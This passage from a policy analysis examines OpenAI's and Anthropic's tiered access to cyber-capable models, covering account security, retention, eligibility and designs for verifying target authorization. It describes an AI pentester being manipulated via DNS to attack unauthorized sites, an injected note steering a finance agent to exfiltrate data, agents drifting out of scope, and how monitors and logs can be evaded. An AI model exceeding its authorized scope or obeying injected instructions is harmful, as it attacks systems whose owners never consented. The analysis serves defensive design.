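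OpenAI published one set of figures on how much the tiers matter. It wrote advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine, and counted how often each model responded.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

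Blue barely changes how often the model complies with the requests OpenAI tested, because removing the filters mostly exposed the model's own refusals. The change is smaller than Saebo and colleagues' findings might suggest, since they attributed 99.5% of closed models' refusals to the providers' filters. Blue is meant for work like malware analysis and checking patches, but OpenAI chose requests from the other end of the range, so these results don't show how useful it is for that work. A customer considering Blue would want the same table for ordinary defensive requests, which the announcement doesn't include.

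"Completed" also overstates what the test counts. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) wrote that the model "responded to" the requests, which is closer. The security vendor Penligent likewise separates a willingness to answer from evidence that an attack would work against realistic defences. On ExploitGym, which requires working exploits, OpenAI reports a success rate of 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. The two tests use different tasks, but a model can clearly respond to requests far more often than it produces a working exploit.

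GPT-5.6-Cyber is more permissive than Sol but doesn't always perform better. It beat Sol on ExploitGym but scored lower on finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better at building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine within the usual limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed with 600 turns. Some Red customers might get better results from Sol for part of their work.

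A high compliance rate also doesn't show that the right people are getting help, because a model that answered every request from everyone would score 100%. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome, which can let someone into a victim's accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The request doesn't specify a client or machine, so any assurance OpenAI has about the purpose comes from having approved the customer.

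### Stolen accounts

An approved account is worth stealing because so much depends on the customer's approval. Both companies have tightened their login rules in ways that guard fairly directly against the thief in the auth-01 example.

Since October 1, individuals in Daybreak have needed a physical security key that follows the FIDO2 standard. When a user logs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the key signs it with a secret that never leaves the key. The signature works only for the real website's address, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey stored in software or synced between devices as a substitute, though users can keep one as a second way to log in.

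OpenAI also switches off passwords, codes sent by text message and ordinary email recovery on these accounts, because a thief could otherwise bypass the hardware key by resetting the password. This also means a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good.

Software can't press a button on a security key, so it needs another way to authenticate. A traditional API key works for whoever holds it until somebody cancels it. Anthropic's Defense tier limits each key to seven days, so a key copied at a random point in its life will work for another three and a half days on average. That is much safer than a key that never expires, but an attack like GTG-1002's can take only hours.

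From December 15, Defense Access will no longer allow API keys. Red Team workspaces in the Console already stay inactive until an administrator turns off API keys. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which the platform running a customer's program confirms the program's identity and the program then receives a temporary credential. A thief who copied that credential would have much less time to use it than a stolen API key.

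A thief can also wait until the tester has logged in and then take over the tester's computer. The device rules make this harder. Red Team customers have to use computers that the organization controls, and Specialized customers need malware protection on them as well. GPT-6 Cyber is also restricted to approved networks by default, which adds another obstacle. These measures don't prevent a tester from willingly letting a friend use the computer.

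Seat limits reduce that risk by limiting how many people have access. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the earlier formula for leaks gives a firm with 75 users about a 0.75% chance of at least one leak, and 500 such firms together about a 98% chance. The cap protects each firm fairly well, but a provider running a large programme should still expect to find intruders in it.

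### Keeping records of confidential work

A provider that expects some intruders will want to monitor approved accounts. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in CVP so that it can watch for misuse. By default, it also requires that people be able to review what its automated systems flag. An attack split into innocent-looking requests, like GTG-1002's, is much easier to recognize if the provider still has the earlier requests.

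The same records can also put the customer at risk. A penetration tester's session with Claude may contain a client's passwords, a map of its network and a list of flaws it hasn't fixed. Many contracts forbid sharing this information. Some filters stay on in every tier, so LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) exaggerates when it says customers accept closer surveillance in exchange for models without filters.

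Anthropic has become more flexible about data retention. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the programme's application form, listed organizations with "zero data retention" agreements as ineligible. By December, an organization that already had an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models could use CVP without retention, but only for internal work. The hired tester's firm would apparently still have to accept retention for its client work, where confidentiality matters most.

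Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support human review of flagged activity, so Anthropic limits CVP there to organizations with a retention exemption. Oddly, this admits customers whose records Anthropic can't review and excludes customers who would allow review. Presumably Anthropic had other grounds for trusting the exempt organizations.

Anthropic's longer-term solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage that they control. This would leave one fewer copy of a client's confidential information on another company's servers. Its effectiveness against misuse will depend on whether customers can delete or withhold the records, since a dishonest firm would have good reason to do so.

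Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, which OpenAI decides on separately. A project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention also has to set up what the company calls Private Safety Processing.

### Who can be turned down

Anthropic's October rules allowed it to refuse access to honest, competent and secure applicants for several reasons that have little to do with their own conduct.

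Anthropic considers whether somebody could force an organization to hand over its access, and the legal environment in which the organization operates. For example, a government might order a local security firm to run the model on its behalf, and the firm might have no lawful way to refuse, however good its paperwork. A similar concern lay behind the June directive on foreign nationals, but Anthropic's approach is more careful because it considers what could happen to the organization rather than each user's nationality. Its results are also harder to predict, since the published factors name no countries.

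Access also depends on who the work is ultimately for. Anthropic takes "a more cautious approach" to organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass the capabilities on or use them for other purposes. Government red teams can still apply for Red Team Access. A contractor that only defends military email servers might reasonably consider this unfair, but Anthropic, as an outsider, would struggle to distinguish it from one that also builds weapons.

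For Specialized Access, the US government takes part in reviewing every new organization. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*, reported that existing Glasswing members move into this tier automatically. They don't need new approval for current models. A foreign grid operator that isn't already a member therefore faces a US government review that existing members avoid. Anthropic says it is working with US officials to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad, and that most infrastructure defenders don't need this tier anyway. The second point is fair for defensive work, but it doesn't help a foreign operator that wants its own red team to test its grid's controls as thoroughly as an American team could.

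Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI says that even a purchase or contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak. A firm that builds its testing business around one of these models therefore takes a commercial risk.

Applicants can contest a company's decision. Anyone Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days and keeps any lower tier already granted. Approved users who are wrongly blocked can fill in a form to have Anthropic staff review their case, according to an email from the company that Fintable (2026) published. OpenAI sends such complaints to its support team. These routes can correct mistakes, but each company reviews its own decisions.

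### Independent researchers

People who work alone can join only the lowest tier at either company, apart from a few exceptions that OpenAI has made for Red. They can analyse malware and confirm that a vulnerability is real, but under the published tiers only organizations can develop exploits. A one-person consultancy can't use Anthropic's package for smaller firms, which requires two certified testers, although a CVE credit in the business's name might still qualify it for access.

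Even the lowest tier may favour established people. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon under the earlier version of CVP. The researcher had the impression that early approvals went to people with public work tied to a specific organization, such as conference talks or named CVEs. This is a guess based on a small group, but it is consistent with the kind of evidence Anthropic now asks firms to provide. Someone just starting out has no such evidence and may need the tools to produce it.

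O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model gives large companies a useful head start, but objects that they depend on open-source software whose maintainers can't afford the same defences and end up subjected to automated bug-hunting. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* questions whether Anthropic's checks are there for safety or to limit its legal liability. The checks could easily serve both purposes, and the motive wouldn't affect how well they work.

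The companies' main reply is that people can benefit from a model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model, and much lower when the user receives only a patch or an alert. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans can have Mythos scan their code this way, but they can't ask it for an exploit. The company also set up a fund of $35 million in Claude credits to help secure open-source software. In October, Anthropic (2026) added OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free regular scans. According to Riley, OpenAI has been extending early access to Astra through Blue to more individual researchers.

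For a volunteer who maintains a popular program, a free scan may well be more useful than a login to Mythos, because it takes less time and skill. Checking and fixing flaws is also now harder than finding them. Glasswing partners found more than 129,000 flaws between April and July, by Anthropic's count, but the company still concluded that it hadn't reduced cyber risk enough. A maintainer who receives a hundred reports needs help checking and fixing them. Anthropic's fund is partly meant to pay for that help, though its first grants are a few large ones to organizations.

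A scan is much less useful to an independent researcher who looks for flaws in other people's products. Claude Security is for code that the customer owns, and a vendor that doubts a report may want to see a working exploit before it acts. The researcher can join a firm that has Red Team Access, write the exploit by hand, or use an open-weight model that requires no identity check.

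## How authority over a target could be checked, and what the signals prove together

OpenAI and Anthropic approve customers, then trust them to attack only systems they have permission to attack. As of December 2026, neither company's published rules describe checking that permission with each target's owner.

OpenAI makes Daybreak customers responsible for testing only systems they own or are authorized to test. Its reviewers may ask about an applicant's organization, security skills and planned work. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* lists the steps for a company: an application form, a business check through Persona, an eligibility decision, settings for users and projects, and a trial request. None of these steps includes a check on the systems the company will test.

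Anthropic comes slightly closer by making some red teams confirm that their tests have advance approval, but the confirmation is the team's own word. Anthropic doesn't describe collecting a list of targets or contacting the people who approve the tests. It also lets approved bug bounty hunters work within a bounty programme's rules, but doesn't describe checking in advance that their work will follow those rules.

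For most customers, the published rules rely on attestation, contract terms and monitoring, though either company may do more in particular cases, such as OpenAI's partner programme.

### Checking each domain

Some companies that sell security tests check the target. AWS Security Agent, an AI tool that runs penetration tests, attacks only domains that the customer has verified, according to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*. The customer can verify a domain by publishing a DNS record or putting a token on the web server, as for a website certificate. For tests inside a private cloud network, AWS instead confirms that the domain name resolves to a private IP address.

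Makers of ordinary security scanners use similar checks. F5 limits penetration tests to domains the customer owns, and accepts a DNS record, an uploaded file or a manual review as evidence of ownership, according to its *Verify Application in Web App Scanning*. An AI company that wanted to check domains could copy these existing methods.

Vendors tend to overstate what that routine proves. Snyk's *Verify domain ownership* tells customers that the check proves they own the domain and "are authorized to run security tests". As with website certificates, it proves only that they could change the domain's records or website. AWS reasons that only owners and authorized administrators can add a file to a web server, but someone who has broken into the server could also add one.

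A domain check can also cover too much. Once a customer verifies example.com by DNS record or web token, AWS accepts all its subdomains without another check, including any that point to a supplier's servers.

The check is too strict for other customers. The hired tester, for instance, can't change auth-01's DNS records, and the client may be slow to help. AWS lets such customers ask its support staff for manual verification and explain why they are authorized. The exception is sensible, but somebody at AWS has to judge a written claim of permission.

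The researcher Richard Fan found another weakness in 2026. Fan manipulated DNS records to get past AWS's check, and the agent tested websites that Fan didn't control. *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, advises customers to reconfirm ownership before every target and action. The agent should stop if a DNS change or redirect takes it outside the authorized environment.

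Even an imperfect domain check could have helped Hugging Face in July, when commercial models refused to analyse its intrusion logs. Its staff could have published a token on the company's website within minutes. The token would have been good evidence of who was asking, though it wouldn't have proved where the logs came from.

A check on the target's cloud account would be tied more closely to the machine than a check on its domain name, which can point at anybody's server. Anthropic already asks some customers to run a command in the cloud account where they use Claude. It could ask the owner of auth-01 to do the same in the account that contains auth-01. Only someone with administrative powers over that account could pass, but those powers don't include the right to permit an attack.

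### Permission that the owner signs

A signed permission would avoid the hired tester's problem with DNS, because the owner could prove control once and then authorize whoever they hired. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) proposes putting the scope of a test in a signed file called a grant. The harness, the software that surrounds a model and carries out its commands, would check the grant before each action.

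dos Santos wants to avoid a scope that exists only in the prompt. An agent working from such a prompt might follow a redirect to somebody else's server, and the operator might learn of it only from the final report. With a grant, nothing the agent does or reads during the test can add a target. The agent can only narrow its scope.

NeuroSploit, a testing tool that dos Santos developed, implements part of this. Its grants rely on a secret shared by the signer and the harness, so a valid signature proves only that someone with the secret made the grant. A tester who runs the harness could therefore have made it. To prevent this, dos Santos recommends that the client sign with a private key that the tester never holds, and that the harness check the signature with the matching public key.

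dos Santos ran six tests of the current version:

| Test | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid grant | Accept | Accepted |
| Altered grant | Refuse | Refused |
| Grant signed with the wrong key | Refuse | Refused |
| Expired grant | Refuse | Flagged as expired |
| Extra machine outside the grant | Drop from scope | Dropped |
| Main target outside the grant | Refuse | Scouted the target and logged the start as allowed |

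The last result is a serious failure because the signature checks worked, but the software didn't compare the main target with the grant when the job began. Dos Santos reports the gap and rates the tool's authorization as partial. The evidence comes from one tool, tested by its own developer, so it mainly shows that signed grants can be built, but are easy to enforce incompletely.

The grant also has to cover the use of AI. Strobes' *Best Practices for AI Penetration Testing*, a vendor's guide, warns that a contract authorizing human testers doesn't automatically authorize an agent to take any action it selects as relevant. XBOW, another vendor, says the scope should specify when a person has to approve an action. A client might also want to decide whether the AI company may store records of the client's weaknesses.

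### Credentials for agents

A related problem is how a website can tell whose AI agent is visiting. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that lets a website verify that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for what it is trying to do. The user issues the credential, which identifies the agent, lists its permissions and carries a cryptographic signature.

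The proposal by South and colleagues builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard people use when they let an app read their calendar, and on OpenID Connect, which adds a way to verify who the user is. In one example, an agent books a flight, and the booking service would store the user's credit card and enforce a spending limit. If the user instead pasted the card number into the prompt and asked the agent to respect a budget, the limit would depend on the agent behaving well.

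This works because the user has authority over their own calendar and money. The hired tester has no authority over auth-01 until the server's owner grants some. A credential issued by the tester would link the agent to the tester but wouldn't prove authority over the server, so the chain would have to start with the owner.

The tester's harness or the AI company has to enforce the limits of an attack, because the target server can't be relied on to do so. An exploit works by getting a server to do something its own checks should have prevented. A booking service, by contrast, can read an agent's credential and refuse to sell a ticket.

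Fernández-Fernández (2026) points out in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that proving an agent's identity and delegated powers doesn't prove that a particular request complies with the policy. The paper explores zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a testing firm could use one to prove to the AI company that a server is on a client's confidential scope list without sharing the list.

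*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol for checking whether a person or agent has the power to act for an organization. The protocol looks up their authority in a record that the organization maintains, and checks that the information is still current every time somebody relies on it. This could catch an authorization signed by a security manager who left last month. It would have helped less in the Iowa courthouse case, where the state and the county disagreed about which of them controlled the building, because they could have disagreed even if each had kept a perfect record of its own officials.

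NIST's work on agent identity was still at an early stage in late 2026. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project on applying identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In an August article, NIST argued that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates them.

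NCCoE was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"). NIST had not yet published a draft project description there, so AI companies have no finished NIST standard for testing agents to adopt.

### Vouching by a bounty platform

A bug bounty platform could confirm some permissions without new cryptography, because it already hosts companies' lists of systems that researchers may test. An AI company could ask the platform whether a researcher belongs to a programme that currently covers auth-01.

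Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays people to find ways around its models' safeguards, already links accounts to a bounty platform. Accepted researchers must open their Claude Console account with an email address supplied by the platform, HackerOne. This connects the account to a researcher HackerOne knows, but it doesn't confirm that the researcher has permission to attack any other target.

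A platform could confirm permission only for companies that run bounty programmes there. Many public programmes accept anyone who follows the rules, so a criminal could join one and have permission to look for flaws until they broke the rules by selling what they found.

Accreditation bodies such as CREST are less useful for this purpose. They can vouch for a testing firm's standards, but they would have to start collecting information about individual jobs to confirm whether a client had agreed to a test.

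### A worked design

The design below is an illustration that combines parts dos Santos, AWS and others describe separately. No source specifies the whole design.

1. The owner of auth-01 creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. The AI company gives the owner two tokens. The owner publishes one on auth-01's domain and places the other in the cloud account that contains the server. The AI company records which systems the owner's key covers.
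3. The AI company contacts the owner's organization, using details it found independently, and confirms that the person holding the key may authorize attacks.
4. The owner signs a grant for the hired tester's firm.
5. The firm submits the grant, and the AI company checks the signature, the dates and the targets.
6. The agent works behind a gateway, a separate system that all its commands and connections must pass through. The gateway blocks everything outside the grant.

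The grant might contain this:

```
Signed by:    the company that owns auth-01
For:          the hired tester's firm, using an AI agent
May attack:   auth-01, at one listed network address
May contact:  the payment firm's server, ordinary requests only
Actions:      guess passwords, exploit flaws found
Valid:        Monday 09:00 to Friday 17:00
Grant number: a random value, to prevent reuse in another job
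```

For each action, the gateway would apply this rule:

```
permit(action, target) =
    the signature matches the owner's key
    AND the owner's key covers the target
    AND the current time is within the grant's dates
    AND the owner has not withdrawn the grant
    AND the action and target are both in the grant
```

The hired tester passes, and so does the owner, who can sign a grant for their own staff. The outside tester now fails, however good their credentials. The thief who has taken over the hired tester's account can still attack auth-01, but can't use the agent on a hospital or a bank. That is much better than an approved account that works on any target.

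The gateway must be outside the model, because hostile text can influence a model. In *The Agent Access Model*, published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Silverlock recommends enforcing limits in both the harness and the network, so that one still works if there is a mistake in the other. Each credential should expire when its task ends. The harness should also hold a separate key that the model never sees, so that a stolen credential is useless by itself.

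Aikido, which sells AI penetration tests, reports that a network block stopped one of its agents from reaching live systems outside the test. The agent had been following an application's normal behaviour, which led towards those systems. This is the vendor's own account, but it illustrates how an agent can go out of scope without anyone intending it.

Silverlock also suggests removing an agent's powers as a task goes on. In the main example, a finance agent can contact a supplier's support desk, but the system closes that connection once the agent reads confidential accounts. A hostile note hidden in the accounts then instructs the agent to send the full history to the support desk, and the attempt fails because the connection is closed. Similarly, once a testing agent finds passwords on auth-01, it could lose any connection it no longer needs.

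The design depends heavily on who runs the gateway. If the testing firm runs it, the firm can switch it off, and the AI company must again trust the firm. If the AI company runs it, records of the attack and perhaps the client's data pass through the AI company's systems. A company that kept thousands of grants would also hold a list of organizations under test, which would be valuable to thieves.

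### Shared servers, suppliers and withdrawn permission

Shared hosting makes it harder to define the target. A small company may rent space on a machine that also serves 200 other companies' websites, all at the same network address. The company can prove control of its domain and sign a grant for its own site, but an exploit that takes over the whole machine would expose the other sites too.

If a gateway allows the shared address, the agent can reach every site on the machine. The gateway could try to allow only the right site's name, but Silverlock notes that encrypted traffic hides most details of a request unless a trusted system decrypts it. The safest options are to get the hosting company's signature as well, or to test a copy of the site on a separate machine.

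Suppliers' systems are a different problem because the agent may need to contact them without attacking them. If auth-01 sends customers to the payment firm's server, blocking that server could stop the agent from testing the whole process. The "may contact" line in the grant therefore allows only ordinary requests. NeuroSploit has similar controls: read-only zones, forbidden methods and limits on how fast the agent can work.

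The gateway will sometimes misclassify requests, because telling an ordinary request from an attack takes judgement. AWS says customers have to verify only the domain they are actively testing, not the other domains the application uses. That is convenient for customers, but it makes it more important to distinguish using a supplier's system from attacking it.

An owner may also withdraw permission early. Suppose the grant for auth-01 runs until Friday, but the system's owner notices customers having trouble on Wednesday and cancels it. For this, dos Santos proposes short-lived grants and a list of withdrawn ones. If the gateway checks that list every five minutes, an agent making three requests a second could send up to 900 more before it stops. Checking the list before every action avoids this, but then the test halts whenever the list is unavailable.

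Withdrawing a grant also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A connection might stay open unless the gateway closes it, and a program that the agent installed on auth-01 on Tuesday could keep running. The testing firm would need to record such programs as it goes so that the owner can remove them.

### Work without a target

Much security research involves no live system. A researcher might give a model the source code or a compiled copy of a popular login program and ask it to find flaws. The program runs on the researcher's own computer, so there is no server owner to sign a grant. The earlier request for a tool to decrypt Chrome cookies is another example.

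Permission from a program's maker isn't an adequate substitute for permission from the owner. Researchers often examine products without the maker's permission, and some makers would refuse it to avoid embarrassment. Thousands of companies may run the same product, and none of them can authorize an attack on the others.

An obvious way for an attacker to get around target checks is to find out which login program the server auth-01 runs, ask a model for an exploit for that program and use it by hand. The attack then doesn't pass through the gateway. Target checks apply only to what an agent does over the network, so they can't limit what a person does with code that a model has written.

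An AI company could keep such work inside a sealed environment and return only a description of the flaw and a fix. That would suit a maintainer better than a researcher who needs a working exploit as proof. For the researcher, the company would still have to rely on identity, past work and the content of the request.

### What a second check adds

A second check reduces the number of malicious users only to the extent that it catches people the first check missed. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people apply for access and 1 in 1,000 is malicious. The first check passes 95% of honest applicants and 20% of malicious ones. The second passes 95% of the remaining honest applicants, while the share of malicious ones it passes varies.

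| Checks | Honest people approved | Malicious people approved | Malicious per 100,000 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99,900 | 100 | 100 |
| First check only | 94,905 | 20 | 21 |
| Second check passes 10% of remaining malicious applicants | 90,160 | 2 | 2 |
| Second check passes 80% of remaining malicious applicants | 90,160 | 16 | 18 |

A thief could steal the signals in the last row together. Someone who controls the hired tester's laptop may get an active login, the approved network connection and a copy of the grant. A thief who passes one check will therefore probably pass the others.

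The two checks together refuse about 10% of honest applicants, or 9,740 people. The second check accounts for 4,745 of them. It turns away 264 honest people for each malicious one it stops if it works well, and 1,186 if the signals are stolen together. By the earlier rule for when to refuse, the second check is justified only if the harm from one malicious user is more than that many times the benefit to one honest user.

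A provider should therefore look for signals controlled by different people. A hardware key and an approved network both protect the hired tester, so a thief who compromises the tester's company may get past both. Confirmation from the target owner's account is more useful because the thief would also have to compromise the owner's company. Criminals running a front company could forge a contract and a client reference, but they would find it harder to place a token on the server of a company they falsely claimed as a client.

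The same honest people can also fail both checks. A self-taught tester who lacks the documents for one check will often lack them for the next. If the same people failed both, the total refused would be closer to 5% than 10%, but those people would have almost no way to get access.

### Why intent stays open

Even if every check were perfect, and the provider knew exactly who the requester is, who controls the server and what the owner has permitted, two testers with identical records could still act differently afterwards. For example, one might give the report to the client while the other sells a copy. Any rule based on those records would have to treat them alike, just as a filter based only on the message had to treat all four people in the auth-01 example alike.

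Insiders, like the ransomware negotiator who sold his clients' secrets, have real permission. An officer who can sign grants for auth-01 could commission a valid test to learn how to rob the company.

Purposes also change. A tester might be honest on Monday, then find a flaw on Wednesday that a criminal gang would buy for ten times the tester's fee. Monday's checks would all have been correct, and repeating them on Wednesday would give the same results, because the tester's name, contract and target haven't changed.

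The hardest problem is that people can reuse results. A criminal who wants to rob a bank could rent a server, install the same login program the bank uses and sign a grant authorizing an attack on that server. The criminal's identity, control of the server and permission could all be genuine. The agent would stay within scope and build a working exploit, which the criminal could then use against the bank.

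How much a target check protects others therefore depends on how well the agent's findings work against their systems. A weak password on auth-01 or a mistake in the company's own code is mostly useful against auth-01, so the owner's permission is very relevant. If the agent finds a flaw in a program that millions of servers run, one owner's permission has little bearing on the risk to the rest.

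### What content checks and monitoring add

Content checks help with this remaining risk because they assess what anyone could do with the answer. A provider could let the agent confirm a flaw on auth-01 but withhold a polished exploit that works on every copy of the program. But the commercial filters tested in CyberDualEval mostly couldn't make that distinction.

Some content is harmful enough to block even with the owner's permission. Anthropic's ban on denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working, applies in every tier. The ban prevents some legitimate work, since an owner might want to test whether auth-01 could survive such an attack. But like the ban on ransomware, it also limits what a thief can do with an approved account.

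A signed grant helps more directly with monitoring, because without one a provider watching an approved tester scan a server has little to compare the activity with. The grant lets the provider look for work outside the agreed dates, attempts to reach unlisted systems, or copying of data that the client wanted left alone.

The provider will still get many false alarms, because so few approved users are malicious. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of malicious users and 1% of honest ones. Among users who passed the two checks in the better case above, it would flag about 900 honest people and 2 malicious ones. Pausing a flagged job and asking the system's owner whether something looks wrong would be more reasonable than banning everyone flagged, and the provider would know from the grant whom to call.

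Good records help to settle disputes later. Silverlock wants the gateway and other outside systems to keep the log, so that it doesn't depend on the model's own account of what it did. dos Santos proposes linking each entry to the one before it:

```
fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n + fingerprint of entry n − 1)
```

A hash is a short digest like the one used in the website certificate test. If somebody changes or removes a log entry, the later hashes no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so dos Santos recommends regularly storing a hash outside that person's control. NeuroSploit detected altered and missing entries in tests, but outside storage was still only planned.

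Even a complete log covers only what passes through the monitored systems. If a tester follows the grant exactly and later sells the report outside those systems, the provider's records will look the same as an honest tester's. But if somebody then uses the reported flaw against auth-01, investigators can at least start with the people who knew about it.
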